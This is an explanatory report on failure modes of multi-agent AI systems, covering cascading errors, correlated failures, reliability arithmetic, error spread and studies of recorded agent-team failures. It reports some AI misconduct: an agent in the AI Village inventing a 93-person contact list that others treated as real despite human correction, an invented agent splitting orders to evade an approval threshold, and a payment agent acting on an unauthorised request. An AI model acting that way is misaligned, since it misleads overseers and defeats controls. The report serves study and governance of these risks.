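# Operational risks of multi-agent AI systems and the problems their oversight leaves unsolved

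## What a multi-agent AI system is and which of its risks are new

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that can affect what the others know or do. An agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) running in a software loop that lets it act through tools such as databases, email and payment systems. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. Some now divide a job among several agents, which pass work to one another, check one another or start further agents.

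Dividing the job among agents can save time, but it adds ways to fail that a single agent doesn't have. One agent can accept another's mistake and build on it. Two agents can share a blind spot, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. After a failure, the explanation may be spread across several agents' records. Companies have had similar problems with their staff and software, and some of the old remedies still work.

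### The loop inside an agent

An agent plans a step towards its goal, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses this loop to define an agent. By this definition, a fixed sequence of calls to a language model is not an agent. The paper uses words such as "plan" to describe a pattern of output, without implying human-like thought.

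Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out formally. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ, which lists the task description and every past action with its result. The model maps that history to an action *a*ₜ, the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, and the software appends the pair to the list:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The software truncates the list when it exceeds a maximum length. An agent works only from its own history, so another agent's discovery can influence it only if that discovery is added to the history. When agents share a job, each has to compress its findings into a form the others can use. Kim and colleagues treat the resulting loss of information as unavoidable in teamwork between agents.

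### Links between agents

The simplest link between agents is a message, in which one agent's output becomes part of another's input. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work or information to another. Agents can also delegate a task to an existing agent or start a new one for it. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the company's coding tool Claude Code works this way. Its main agent edits files itself and sends subagents to search a large codebase. Each subagent keeps a separate history and returns condensed findings from it.

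Shared files are easier to overlook as a way for errors to spread, because no agent addresses another. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for the list over four days, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. In this case, using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading.

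Multi-agent systems can be very large. In November 2026 Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most ordinary businesses work at a much smaller scale, and the firms that Gradient Institute consulted in mid-2026 seldom connected agents on purpose outside software development.

### Four topologies

The topology of a multi-agent system is the pattern of which agents can send information to which others. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies and measure how much more coordination work each needed than a single agent on the same kinds of task.

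| Topology | Who can send to whom | How the system reaches a result | Extra work relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | 58% |
| Centralised | Orchestrator to workers and back | The orchestrator assigns parts, reviews results in rounds and combines them | 285% |
| Decentralised | Every agent to every other | Agents debate in rounds until they reach consensus | 263% |
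| Hybrid | Orchestrator and workers, plus some workers to each other | The orchestrator combines results after limited exchange between workers | 515% |

Independent workers never communicate, so they cannot mislead one another. But in the version that Kim and colleagues tested, nothing catches a worker's mistake, because the aggregator only joins the answers together. An orchestrator can check the workers' answers, but it is also a bottleneck. If one worker finds something that bears on another's work, the orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on, and Anthropic reports that critical details often get lost over several such handoffs. The workers usually cannot see the whole task, so it is hard for them to notice when the orchestrator has divided it wrongly.

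Peer agents communicate directly without a central agent, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Four agents can form six pairs, while twenty can form 190. A hybrid system keeps a central orchestrator but also lets some agents communicate directly, so both information and errors can spread by a shorter route.

Many business processes look more like a chain, in which each agent hands its work to the next. The four topologies do not include the chain as a separate type, but an orchestrator that calls its workers one after another produces much the same flow.

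### An insurance claim and five ways to mishandle it

Suppose a home insurer handles claims with four agents. An intake agent reads the customer's documents and opens a claim file. An assessment agent compares the claim with the policy and sets an amount. A fraud-check agent looks for signs of deception, and a payment agent sends the money. Each hands the claim to the next, all four can read and write the claim file, and all four run on a language model from the same company.

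The example is invented, but insurers run systems like it. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled in power cuts. Seven agents plan the workflow, guard data security, check the customer's coverage, confirm the weather event, look for fraud, calculate the payout and write a summary for the person who decides on payment. The agents take less than five minutes. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that overall processing time fell from around seven days to less than one. The human decision is a safeguard, but the person bases it on a summary that an agent wrote.

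In the invented system, the first claim is for a burst pipe, with a repair invoice for A$2,400.00. The intake agent misplaces the decimal point and records A$24,000. The assessment agent confirms that the policy covers burst pipes up to A$50,000 and approves the sum. The fraud-check agent finds that the approved sum matches the recorded sum, and the payment agent pays ten times what the customer is owed. Each later agent applied its rule correctly to a wrong number. This is a cascading failure, in which one agent's error spreads through the system because other agents accept it.

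Stricter handoffs between agents would help only to a limited extent. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text, and give the example of an insurance handoff with fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. A missing date would then be easy to see, but finding a wrong amount would still require comparing it with the invoice.

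Another customer sends a forged invoice. The insurer pays only if the assessment agent and the fraud-check agent both accept an invoice as genuine. Both accept this one, because they run on the same model and it fails to detect this kind of forgery. The insurer treated the two approvals as independent evidence, but the second added little to the first. Errors that different agents tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

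A third claim is honest but goes unpaid for weeks. The intake agent summarises the cause of the leak as "unclear", a fair reading of a vague letter. The fraud-check agent therefore raises the claim's risk score slightly, and the payment agent places claims with raised scores at the back of the queue. An investigator with a complete trace, meaning the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs, can follow each step and still find no decisive error. Several individually reasonable actions together caused the delay, which is called diffuse causation. If the trace has gaps, the investigator cannot establish that this is what happened.

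The intake agent has no permission to move money. When a customer writes to request an emergency advance, it forwards the request as a task to the payment agent, which does have permission. The payment agent treats a message from inside the system as authorized and pays before anyone has assessed the claim. This pattern, called a confused deputy, can defeat many kinds of process, with or without AI. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially susceptible because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

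Then a storm brings thousands of claims in one night, and the next morning the company that supplies the agents' underlying language model has an outage. All four agents stop at once because they all depend on that model, and the insurer may no longer employ enough people to work through the queue by hand. Real insurers are building ties with model vendors. Allianz, for example, is developing agents with Anthropic to handle motor and health insurance work from intake documents to claims processing.

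### Three meanings of "new"

Some failures, such as misunderstandings between agents, require more than one agent. The intake agent's unauthorised request also needs a second agent to grant it. False agreement is a slightly less clear case, because a single agent that reviews its own work can also confirm its own mistake. But people would not mistake self-review for a second opinion, as they might when another agent agrees.

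Other failures begin as one agent's ordinary error, which then spreads to the agents that use its output. An agent working alone can misread an invoice, but in a chain the misread figure also passes through an assessment and a fraud check, and ends up looking verified. Much of what people describe as multi-agent risk is of this kind, so making individual agents more reliable reduces it.

Under the third meaning, a risk is new when an existing control depends on an assumption about people that fails for agents. A company that separates the approval of a claim from its payment assumes that two people are unlikely to share the same mistake or the same dishonest plan. That assumption fails for two copies of one model. Reid and colleagues list further assumptions that fail when agents replace people. Errors can spread faster than a supervisor can step in. Agents may exist only for the length of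 a task, so dismissal and legal liability do not deter them. Their messages to one another may drift into forms that people cannot follow. An organisation can carry over a sound, long-established control without noticing that the assumption behind it no longer holds.

Which risks count as new also depends on the comparison. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) separates failures unique to agentic systems, such as agent impersonation, from existing ones that agents amplify, such as memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in a system's stored memory. Because the taxonomy compares agentic systems with AI without agents, its "novel" group includes failures that can happen to an agent working alone, such as agent compromise.

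### Gradient Institute's six failure modes

A year before its report on agents that cross organisational boundaries, Gradient Institute examined the simpler case in which one organisation controls every agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six failure modes and illustrates each with an invented case.

*Cascading reliability failures* start when an otherwise competent agent makes a mistake that a person would not expect of it. For example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders materials at premium prices, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Of the six risks, only this one is also attributed to an agent working alone.

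*Inter-agent communication failures* can happen without any such lapse. For example, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

*Monoculture collapse* happens when agents that run on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs. For example, if five fraud-detection agents share a base model and all miss a new scheme, the system reports high confidence because they agree. This can happen even if the agents never communicate, because the flaw is in how the organisation specified the system. *Conformity bias* arises when agents communicate and start to agree with one another. If one agent on a panel planning a product launch argues early for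 social media, others agree, and each agreement makes the remaining agents more likely to do the same.

*Deficient theory of mind* is a failure to model what other agents know and are about to do. For example, a retailer's forecasting agent correctly predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles. Both the inventory agent and the pricing agent use this forecast. The inventory agent orders heavily, assuming current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. As a result, the warehouse fills with consoles that nobody buys.

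*Mixed motive dynamics* arise when agents pursue conflicting targets. For example, one agent must keep products in stock while another must keep cash available. The cash agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

The six cases explain how these failures happen but not how often. The 2025 report acknowledges that little data existed on real failures of agent systems, and that companies have reputational reasons to keep such failures quiet. It claims that these failures may be more common among agents than in human teams, based on reasoning about how language models behave: a person who received an order for ten times the usual quantity would probably question it, whereas an agent typically accepts the figure. This is plausible, but the report does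 not directly compare agents with human teams.

### Older counterparts

Most of the six risks have parallels in large companies, where staff misread memos, committees settle on the first confident proposal, and departments game each other's targets. Companies respond by limiting each role's permissions, separating duties, keeping audit trails and vetting suppliers. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to extend these practices to agents instead of inventing replacements. The parallel is weakest for practices that depend on accountability. An agent cannot be held accountable for a bad decision as a human claims assessor can, so a person has to be accountable for what the agent decides.

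Some multi-agent risks also occur in distributed software, in which many programs run at once and share data. When two agents write to the same file at the same time, engineers can lock the file, keep versions or divide it into parts. Anthropic distinguishes these solved problems from reactive loops, in which one agent writes a finding, a second responds, the first responds to the response, and the exchange costs money without converging. Locking doesn't prevent these loops because the writes don't conflict. The system needs an explicit rule for stopping, such as a time budget or a set number of rounds without a new finding. Vendor outages are also familiar to any business that depends on one supplier.

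Automated trading is a natural comparison when many programs make the same mistake at high speed. Reid and colleagues suggested in 2025 that financial-analysis agents with a shared flaw could place the same erroneous trades together and destabilise part of a market. They described this as a possible consequence of monoculture and did not cite a recorded case.

### Four practices under strain

Reid and colleagues (2026) identify four governance practices that multi-agent systems strain. Their report covers systems ranging from one organisation's own agents to agents that meet unknown counterparties on the open internet. Attribution, one of the four practices, means working out which agents' or principals' actions led to an outcome. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. With one agent, attribution mostly requires keeping records. In the case of the honest claim that went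 unpaid, good records trace the outcome to three agents but don't identify a culprit.

Authorisation means ensuring that each agent has a mandate from a principal. For a single agent, the organisation can compare each action with a list of permissions. Once agents delegate, it also has to check whether a request passed between agents still has the principal's authority, and whether an agent that starts another has given it more power than the task requires. The payment agent in the example acted within its own permissions throughout, and the fault was in the request it received.

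Oversight means that the people responsible can see what agents are doing, understand it and intervene. Adding agents gives reviewers more actions to check and spreads the reasons for each decision over more places, which makes decisions harder to reconstruct. At some point the agents act too fast or too often for reviewers to keep up, which is known as oversight saturation.

Evaluation means establishing that a system is fit for its purpose, before deployment and throughout its use. The insurer could test its four agents separately and pass them all. The fraud-check agent might perform very well when given correct amounts, but that test would not show what it does with a wrong amount that the assessment agent has already approved. To find out, the insurer has to run the four agents together over many claims, with faults introduced where one agent passes its output to the next. This takes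 more work and still covers only the faults that someone thought to introduce.

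## What reliability theory predicts for chains and groups of agents

An insurer that has tested its four agents separately knows roughly how often each one errs. Reliability theory, the branch of engineering that calculates how often a system works from how often its parts work, can predict the whole system's error rate from those figures. The calculation is simple, but it depends on assumptions about how the agents' errors are related, and changing those assumptions can more than double the predicted error rate.

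### Chains in which every step must be right

Suppose a job takes *n* steps, every step has to be right, and each is right with probability *p* regardless of the others. The first two steps are both right with probability *p* × *p*, and each further step multiplies the result by *p* again:

P(chain right) = *p*ⁿ

If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes software for automating clinical workflows, applies the same formula to an observed success rate of 97.08% per call to an outside service. Five such calls would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 74%.

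Now let a checker examine each step and catch a share *d* of the errors, and suppose the agents correct whatever it catches. An error then survives a step with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the chain succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]ⁿ

If each step is 95% reliable and the checker catches 80% of errors, each step becomes 99% reliable and the reliability of the ten-step chain rises from 60% to 90%. If the checker catches only half the errors, the chain's reliability rises to 78%. Both figures hold only if the checker never spoils correct work.

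Checking only the final result takes less work. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) derives the odds that an accepted result is right. They equal the odds before the check multiplied by β/α, where β is the share of right results that the checker accepts and α is the share of wrong results it accepts. The ten-step chain is right 60% of the time, so its odds are about 1.5 to 1. A checker that accepts 95% of right results and 20% of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 4.75, so about 88% of the results it accepts are right. It also rejects about 35% of all results, which someone then has to redo.

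If a checker accepts right and wrong results equally often, β/α is one and the results it accepts are no more likely to be right than unchecked ones. The insurer's fraud-check agent had this problem with misplaced decimal points, because the two sums it compared contained the same mistake.

### Dependence and later correction

The chain formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier error. Aksu shows that without the first assumption, ten steps that are each 95% reliable will all succeed in between 50% and 95% of runs. The rate is 50% if every error falls in a different run and 95% if the errors all fall in the same runs. If later steps can repair errors, the success rate can exceed 95%, because a run can succeed even when some of its steps went wrong.

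Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of error correction with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of all runs have still not failed after 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the figure is about 60%. The parameters are invented, but the comparison suggests that in long chains, noticing errors early can matter as much as making few of them.

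In one large test, the chain formula was much too pessimistic for long sequences. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on sequences of up to 20 linked tasks in simulated business software, and predicted each model's success on a sequence by multiplying its success rates on the separate tasks. For two tasks, the prediction matched the actual success rate of about 84%. For 20 tasks, the prediction was 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time.

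Part of the gap came from the grading, which checked only the final task and the earlier tasks that later work depended on. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model which handles the early tasks in a simulated environment tends to handle the later ones, so failures cluster in certain runs. The test used single agents, so it does not show how a chain of separate agents would perform when each receives only a summary of the previous agent's work.

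There is less evidence on handoffs. If errors are independent, misunderstandings between agents should become more common as the number of handoffs rises. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, found this pattern in 1,012 records of agent teams, but the evidence came almost entirely from one framework, Magentic-One, because most of the others varied too little in their number of handoffs. He estimates that about one brief in sixteen goes off target, which means ten briefs would all be on target only 53% of the time. The estimate may be too high, since a run that goes wrong tends to loop and so produces more handoffs.

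Researchers also cannot easily tell from success rates whether the risk of failure at each step stays constant during a task, as the formula assumes. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that it does, but concluded in 2026 that it probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why comparisons across tasks cannot settle the question. If steps are 99% reliable in half of all tasks and 90% reliable in the other half, agents will fail most of the harder tasks early. The tasks still running will then be mostly easy ones, so the average failure rate per step falls even though it stays constant within each task.

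### The limit on amplification among independent subtasks

Similar arithmetic applies when agents work in parallel. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers *n* agents with separate subtasks, each wrong with probability *p*, and a combiner that joins their answers without checking them. The joint result is wrong if any answer is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Banu defines error amplification as this probability divided by *p* and proves that it cannot exceed *n*, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, *np*. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*).

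In Banu's example, three coding agents each draft part of a software change, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The combined change is wrong 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71 over a single agent's error rate. A reviewer that catches half the errors lowers the combined rate to about 14.3%, an amplification of 1.43.

The theorem assumes independent errors, but the limit of *n* would hold without that assumption, because the chance that at least one error occurs is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. The limit does assume that each agent errs as often in a team as it does alone. If one agent's mistake makes another more likely to err, a value of *p* measured on agents working alone is too low.

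Banu's baseline is the chance of getting one subtask wrong, but a single agent that did all *n* subtasks at the same error rate would run the same total risk as the team. The factor of *n* therefore reflects the amount of work, and splitting that work among several agents does not in itself increase the risk. Kim and colleagues measured amplification as a different ratio, comparing the error rates of teams and single agents over mixed tasks. Banu takes their results as support for the ranking of topologies but warns against reading them as estimates of *n* or *d*.

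### When an error spreads

Agents that read one another's output can pass errors on. Suppose that an agent's output reaches *k* other agents, and that each of them accepts an error in it with probability *a*. The average number of further agents that adopt the error is

*R* = *k* × *a*

If every agent that adopts the error passes it on in the same way, the error keeps spreading when *R* is above one and tends to die out when *R* is below one. Epidemiologists use the same condition for infections.

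If a faulty agent has four receivers and each accepts the error 40% of the time, *R* is 1.6. One faulty agent then leads on average to 1.6 more in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 4.1 in the third, as long as there are enough agents the error hasn't reached. A check that halves acceptance to 20% lowers *R* to 0.8, and the rounds shrink to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. The average total over all rounds is 1/(1 − *R*), which here is five agents including the first, so a check that brings *R* below 1 can still leave four more agents with the wrong information.

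These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. If the receivers decide independently, then even at an average of 1.6 the error dies out without any check about 23% of the time. In 13% of cases, none of the first four receivers accepts it.

A one-way chain cannot meet the condition for growth, because each agent passes its output to only one other. An error can still travel the whole chain. If each agent accepts the error 90% of the time, it survives three handoffs in 73% of cases. The misplaced decimal point in the insurance claim reached every agent this way, one at a time.

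Agents may also drop an error they once accepted. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, include this in a model of teams that exchange messages in rounds. In their model an error grows at first if

adoption rate per link × connectivity > correction rate

In this model, connectivity describes the whole network and equals *k* if every agent receives messages from *k* others. A higher correction rate can offset the effect of extra links between agents. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to teams with four different topologies, they estimated correction rates of 2.5% per round or less.

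Cutting links between agents slows the spread of errors, but it also gives each agent fewer opinions to draw on. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a network can contain errors and still give agents enough opinions to be reliable. In the paper's example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and each takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours. To be right 90% of the time, every agent needs at least 16 neighbours. If agents accept a third of the errors that reach them, and links carry errors at the rate the example assumes, *R* stays below one only with fewer than 25 neighbours, which leaves a usable range of 16 to 24. If agents accept two thirds, no network meets both requirements. The result changes if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, because adding links then weakens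 the existing ones and leaves *R* unchanged.

Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3. They planted a false answer in one copy and counted how many neighbours adopted it. The averages were 0.67 of two neighbours, 1.33 of four and 1.67 of five, which is a third in each case. But the prompts stated how reliable each source was, and the model followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents to an error when the acceptance rate is constant, but it does not show how readily a model accepts errors when it isn't told how reliable its sources are.

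The threshold of one is less dependable when transmission is uneven. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) shows that an infection can persist even when each case infects fewer than one other person on average, if people who infect many others tend to infect people who also do so. Something similar could happen among agents if one model found an error especially convincing and copies of that model mostly talked to one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that shared causes of failure, repeated contact and limited capacity can also shift the threshold, and recommends estimating *R* in each deployment.

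### Voting when errors have a shared cause

Organisations often add agents to make a group more reliable than its members. For example, three agents might answer the same yes-or-no question, each wrong 10% of the time, with the majority deciding. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for one agent.

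Now suppose that half of each agent's errors have a shared cause, such as a type of forgery that their common model cannot recognise. In 5% of cases, this cause makes all three wrong at once. In the other 95%, each agent errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. At least two agents err in about 0.8% of those cases. The majority is therefore wrong about 5.8% of the time, roughly twice as often as before, although no single agent has become less accurate.

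Adding agents hardly helps when their errors share a cause. With five agents, the majority would be wrong 0.9% of the time if errors were independent, but 5.1% of the time with the shared cause. Adding more agents cannot bring the second rate below 5%.

Engineers call such events common-cause failures. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the work on them, and its first modelling guideline dates from 1975. The calculation above is a version of the beta-factor method, which assigns a fixed share of each component's failures to a common cause (ReliaSoft, *The Beta Factor Method*). In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the method to redundant software in control systems. They look for both the original fault and the features that couple the components. For agents, those features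 could include a shared model, prompt or source document.

According to Aksu, a shared cause puts a floor under the error rate only when it can push the group below chance. If an unusually blurred invoice raised each agent's error rate to 40%, and their remaining errors were independent, a large enough group would still usually reach the right answer. At 60%, a larger group would be wrong more often than a smaller one.

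### The effective number of independent agents

The correlation ρ measures how strongly two agents' errors tend to occur together. It is 0 when one agent being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong, and 1 when the two are always right or wrong together. In the shared-cause example, ρ is about 0.47, so when one agent is wrong, each of the others is wrong 53% of the time, compared with 10% overall.

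When every pair of agents has the same correlation, the effective number of independent agents is

*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) takes the formula from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples of people who resemble one another. Averaging *N* independent votes divides their variance by *N*. Averaging correlated votes reduces the variance by less, because the votes partly repeat one another. The formula gives the number of independent votes that would reduce it equally. The three agents with a shared cause count as about 1.5 independent agents. However many agents join, the effective number stays below 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. That limit is 2.1 for these agents and ten for a group with a correlation of 0.1.

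Groups with the same effective number can have different majority error rates. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, gives a formula for three voters when the difficulty of cases varies along a continuous scale. With the same individual error rate of 10% and ρ of 0.47 as in the shared-cause example, the formula gives a majority error rate of 8.6%, compared with 5.8% in that example. Any two agents err together equally often under both patterns. But in the shared-cause example, when two agents err together, the third nearly always errs too, so the majority is wrong in fewer cases.

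*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation among independent samples of one model to differences in question difficulty, since some questions are hard for every copy. Discussion can raise the correlation further. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, each round of messages removes a fixed share of the remaining disagreement. If five agents start with a correlation of 0.3 and each round removes 30% of their disagreement, then after two rounds the correlation is about 0.66 and the effective number of agents has dropped from 2.3 to 1.4. This correlation measures agreement between answers, so it can also rise because discussion has led the agents to the right answer. A vote after discussion can therefore be more accurate than one before it, even though the agents' agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

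### Accidents without a faulty part

All these calculations start with an error in a part. Three older schools of thought about industrial accidents deal with problems caused by how the parts fit together.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Such systems combine two properties. Their parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another with little slack or time to intervene. Adding safety devices can increase the risk, because the devices add more interactions.

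Each of the insurer's problems has one of these properties. The misplaced decimal point led to a payment within moments, but through a simple, foreseeable sequence. The claim that went unpaid for weeks involved an unplanned interaction between three agents, but there was plenty of time to notice it. A system with both properties, in which many agents write to shared files and act on them at once, would be closer to what Perrow described. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying the theory to a particular deployment requires describing the interactions actually present. Coupling is also easier to loosen in software than in a reactor. The insurer could, for example, hold every large payment for a day.

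Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to Perrow's theory by studying organisations that ran hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, encouraged staff to report small errors, had people check one another's work, and let the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and found a series of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's better.

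Operators of agents can copy some of these practices, such as rehearsing failures and investigating near misses. Mutual checking is harder to copy, because agents that share a model may miss the same errors. The school's evidence therefore supports placing skilled people around the agents more than it supports having agents check one another.

The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this view to AI. On this view, an accident can happen even when no component has failed. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and identify system states that could lead to them. They then set rules to keep the system out of those states, and ask who or what enforces each rule, and using what information. A controller can cause harm by omitting a necessary action, taking an unsafe one, acting at the wrong time, or stopping too soon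 or too late.

For the insurer, one such rule is that no payment may exceed the invoice. Nothing enforced this rule in the decimal-point case, but the payment agent could enforce it by reading the total from the invoice itself. The insurer can find this gap without knowing how often any agent errs, which makes Leveson's method the most practical of the three for agents under one organisation's control. The method is harder to apply when the agents belong to different companies, because there may be no one with the authority to impose a rule on all of them. It also depends on analysts foreseeing the dangerous state, and it doesn't estimate how likely that state is to occur.

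### Rates that only measurement can supply

None of these theories supplies the rates at which agents accept errors, correct them or make them together, and small differences in those rates can reverse a prediction. With four receivers, an acceptance rate of 20% gives an *R* of 0.8 and the error dies out, while a rate of 30% gives an *R* of 1.2 and the error spreads.

Some evidence suggests that operators could measure such rates for each agent and then calculate how the team will behave. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in the inputs of agents running on three Qwen models and recorded how much each agent's output changed. They combined these responses along the links between agents in six kinds of team to predict how much an error would change the final answer. The rank correlation between predicted and observed effects averaged 0.84,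 compared with 0.47 for a statistical model fitted directly to the whole system. Because the method measures responses to errors that are already present, an operator would also have to know how often such errors arise in the team's own work to predict how often the team will fail.

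## Studies of recorded failures in agent teams

Researchers read the traces of failed runs to find out which mistakes agent teams make on their own. The best-known such study is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley. It sorts failures into 14 types, in a classification called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Later researchers have applied the same types to newer models and other kinds of agents.

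### From 150 traces to 14 failure modes

The Berkeley team began without a list of expected failures. Six annotators read 150 traces of agent teams working on benchmarks, standard sets of test problems in areas such as programming and mathematics. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The annotators described whatever went wrong, then compared descriptions and grouped similar ones. Social scientists call this method grounded theory.

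Three annotators tested the resulting definitions by labelling the same traces separately, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions that had caused them. Their agreement reached a Cohen's κ of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who know the definitions well can therefore apply them consistently, but newcomers might agree less often, because these annotators had refined the definitions together.

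Annotators can agree much less when the task is stricter. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which used a different classification, three annotators had to name the exact set of problems in each failed run, as well as the main problem and where it occurred. All three fully matched the final label in only 35% of 536 cases, and none did in 19%.

Because reading traces takes so long, the Berkeley team then had OpenAI's o1 model label them, using the definitions and some worked examples. Its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time, with a κ of 0.77. The 94% figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because most failure modes are absent from most traces and "absent" is usually the right answer. The model found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked matched human labels.

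The researchers used this annotator to extend their dataset to 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks for building agent teams: AG2, AppWorld, ChatDev, HyperAgent, Magentic-One, MetaGPT and OpenManus. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama.

The table gives each mode's share of all failures in the dataset. One run can contain several failures, so these are not shares of runs.

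| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Step repetition | An agent repeats a step it has already completed | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent forgets recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
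| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent takes over another agent's job | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds although information is unclear or missing | 6.8% |
| | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason and loses its progress | 2.2% |
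| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something another needs | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but lets a wrong result through | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | The agents skip all or part of a check | 8.2% |
| | Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have finished | 6.2% |

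These shares come from the latest version of the study. An earlier version reported 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three categories, and some later papers, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still quote those figures.

The most frequent failure modes are mundane. An agent repeats a search although it already has the result, or a group solving a maths problem keeps discussing it after finding the answer. In a reasoning–action mismatch, an agent might decide to read a log file and then run an unrelated command. Agents also break requirements. When the Berkeley team asked ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, the agents delivered one that accepts board coordinates.

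Most of the failures recorded in these agent teams could also happen to an agent working alone. Four modes concern an exchange between agents (failing to ask for clarification, resetting a conversation, ignoring input and withholding information), and together they account for about 12% of the total. Reasoning–action mismatch is the largest mode in the inter-agent category, but it happens inside one agent.

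### Misunderstandings at handoffs

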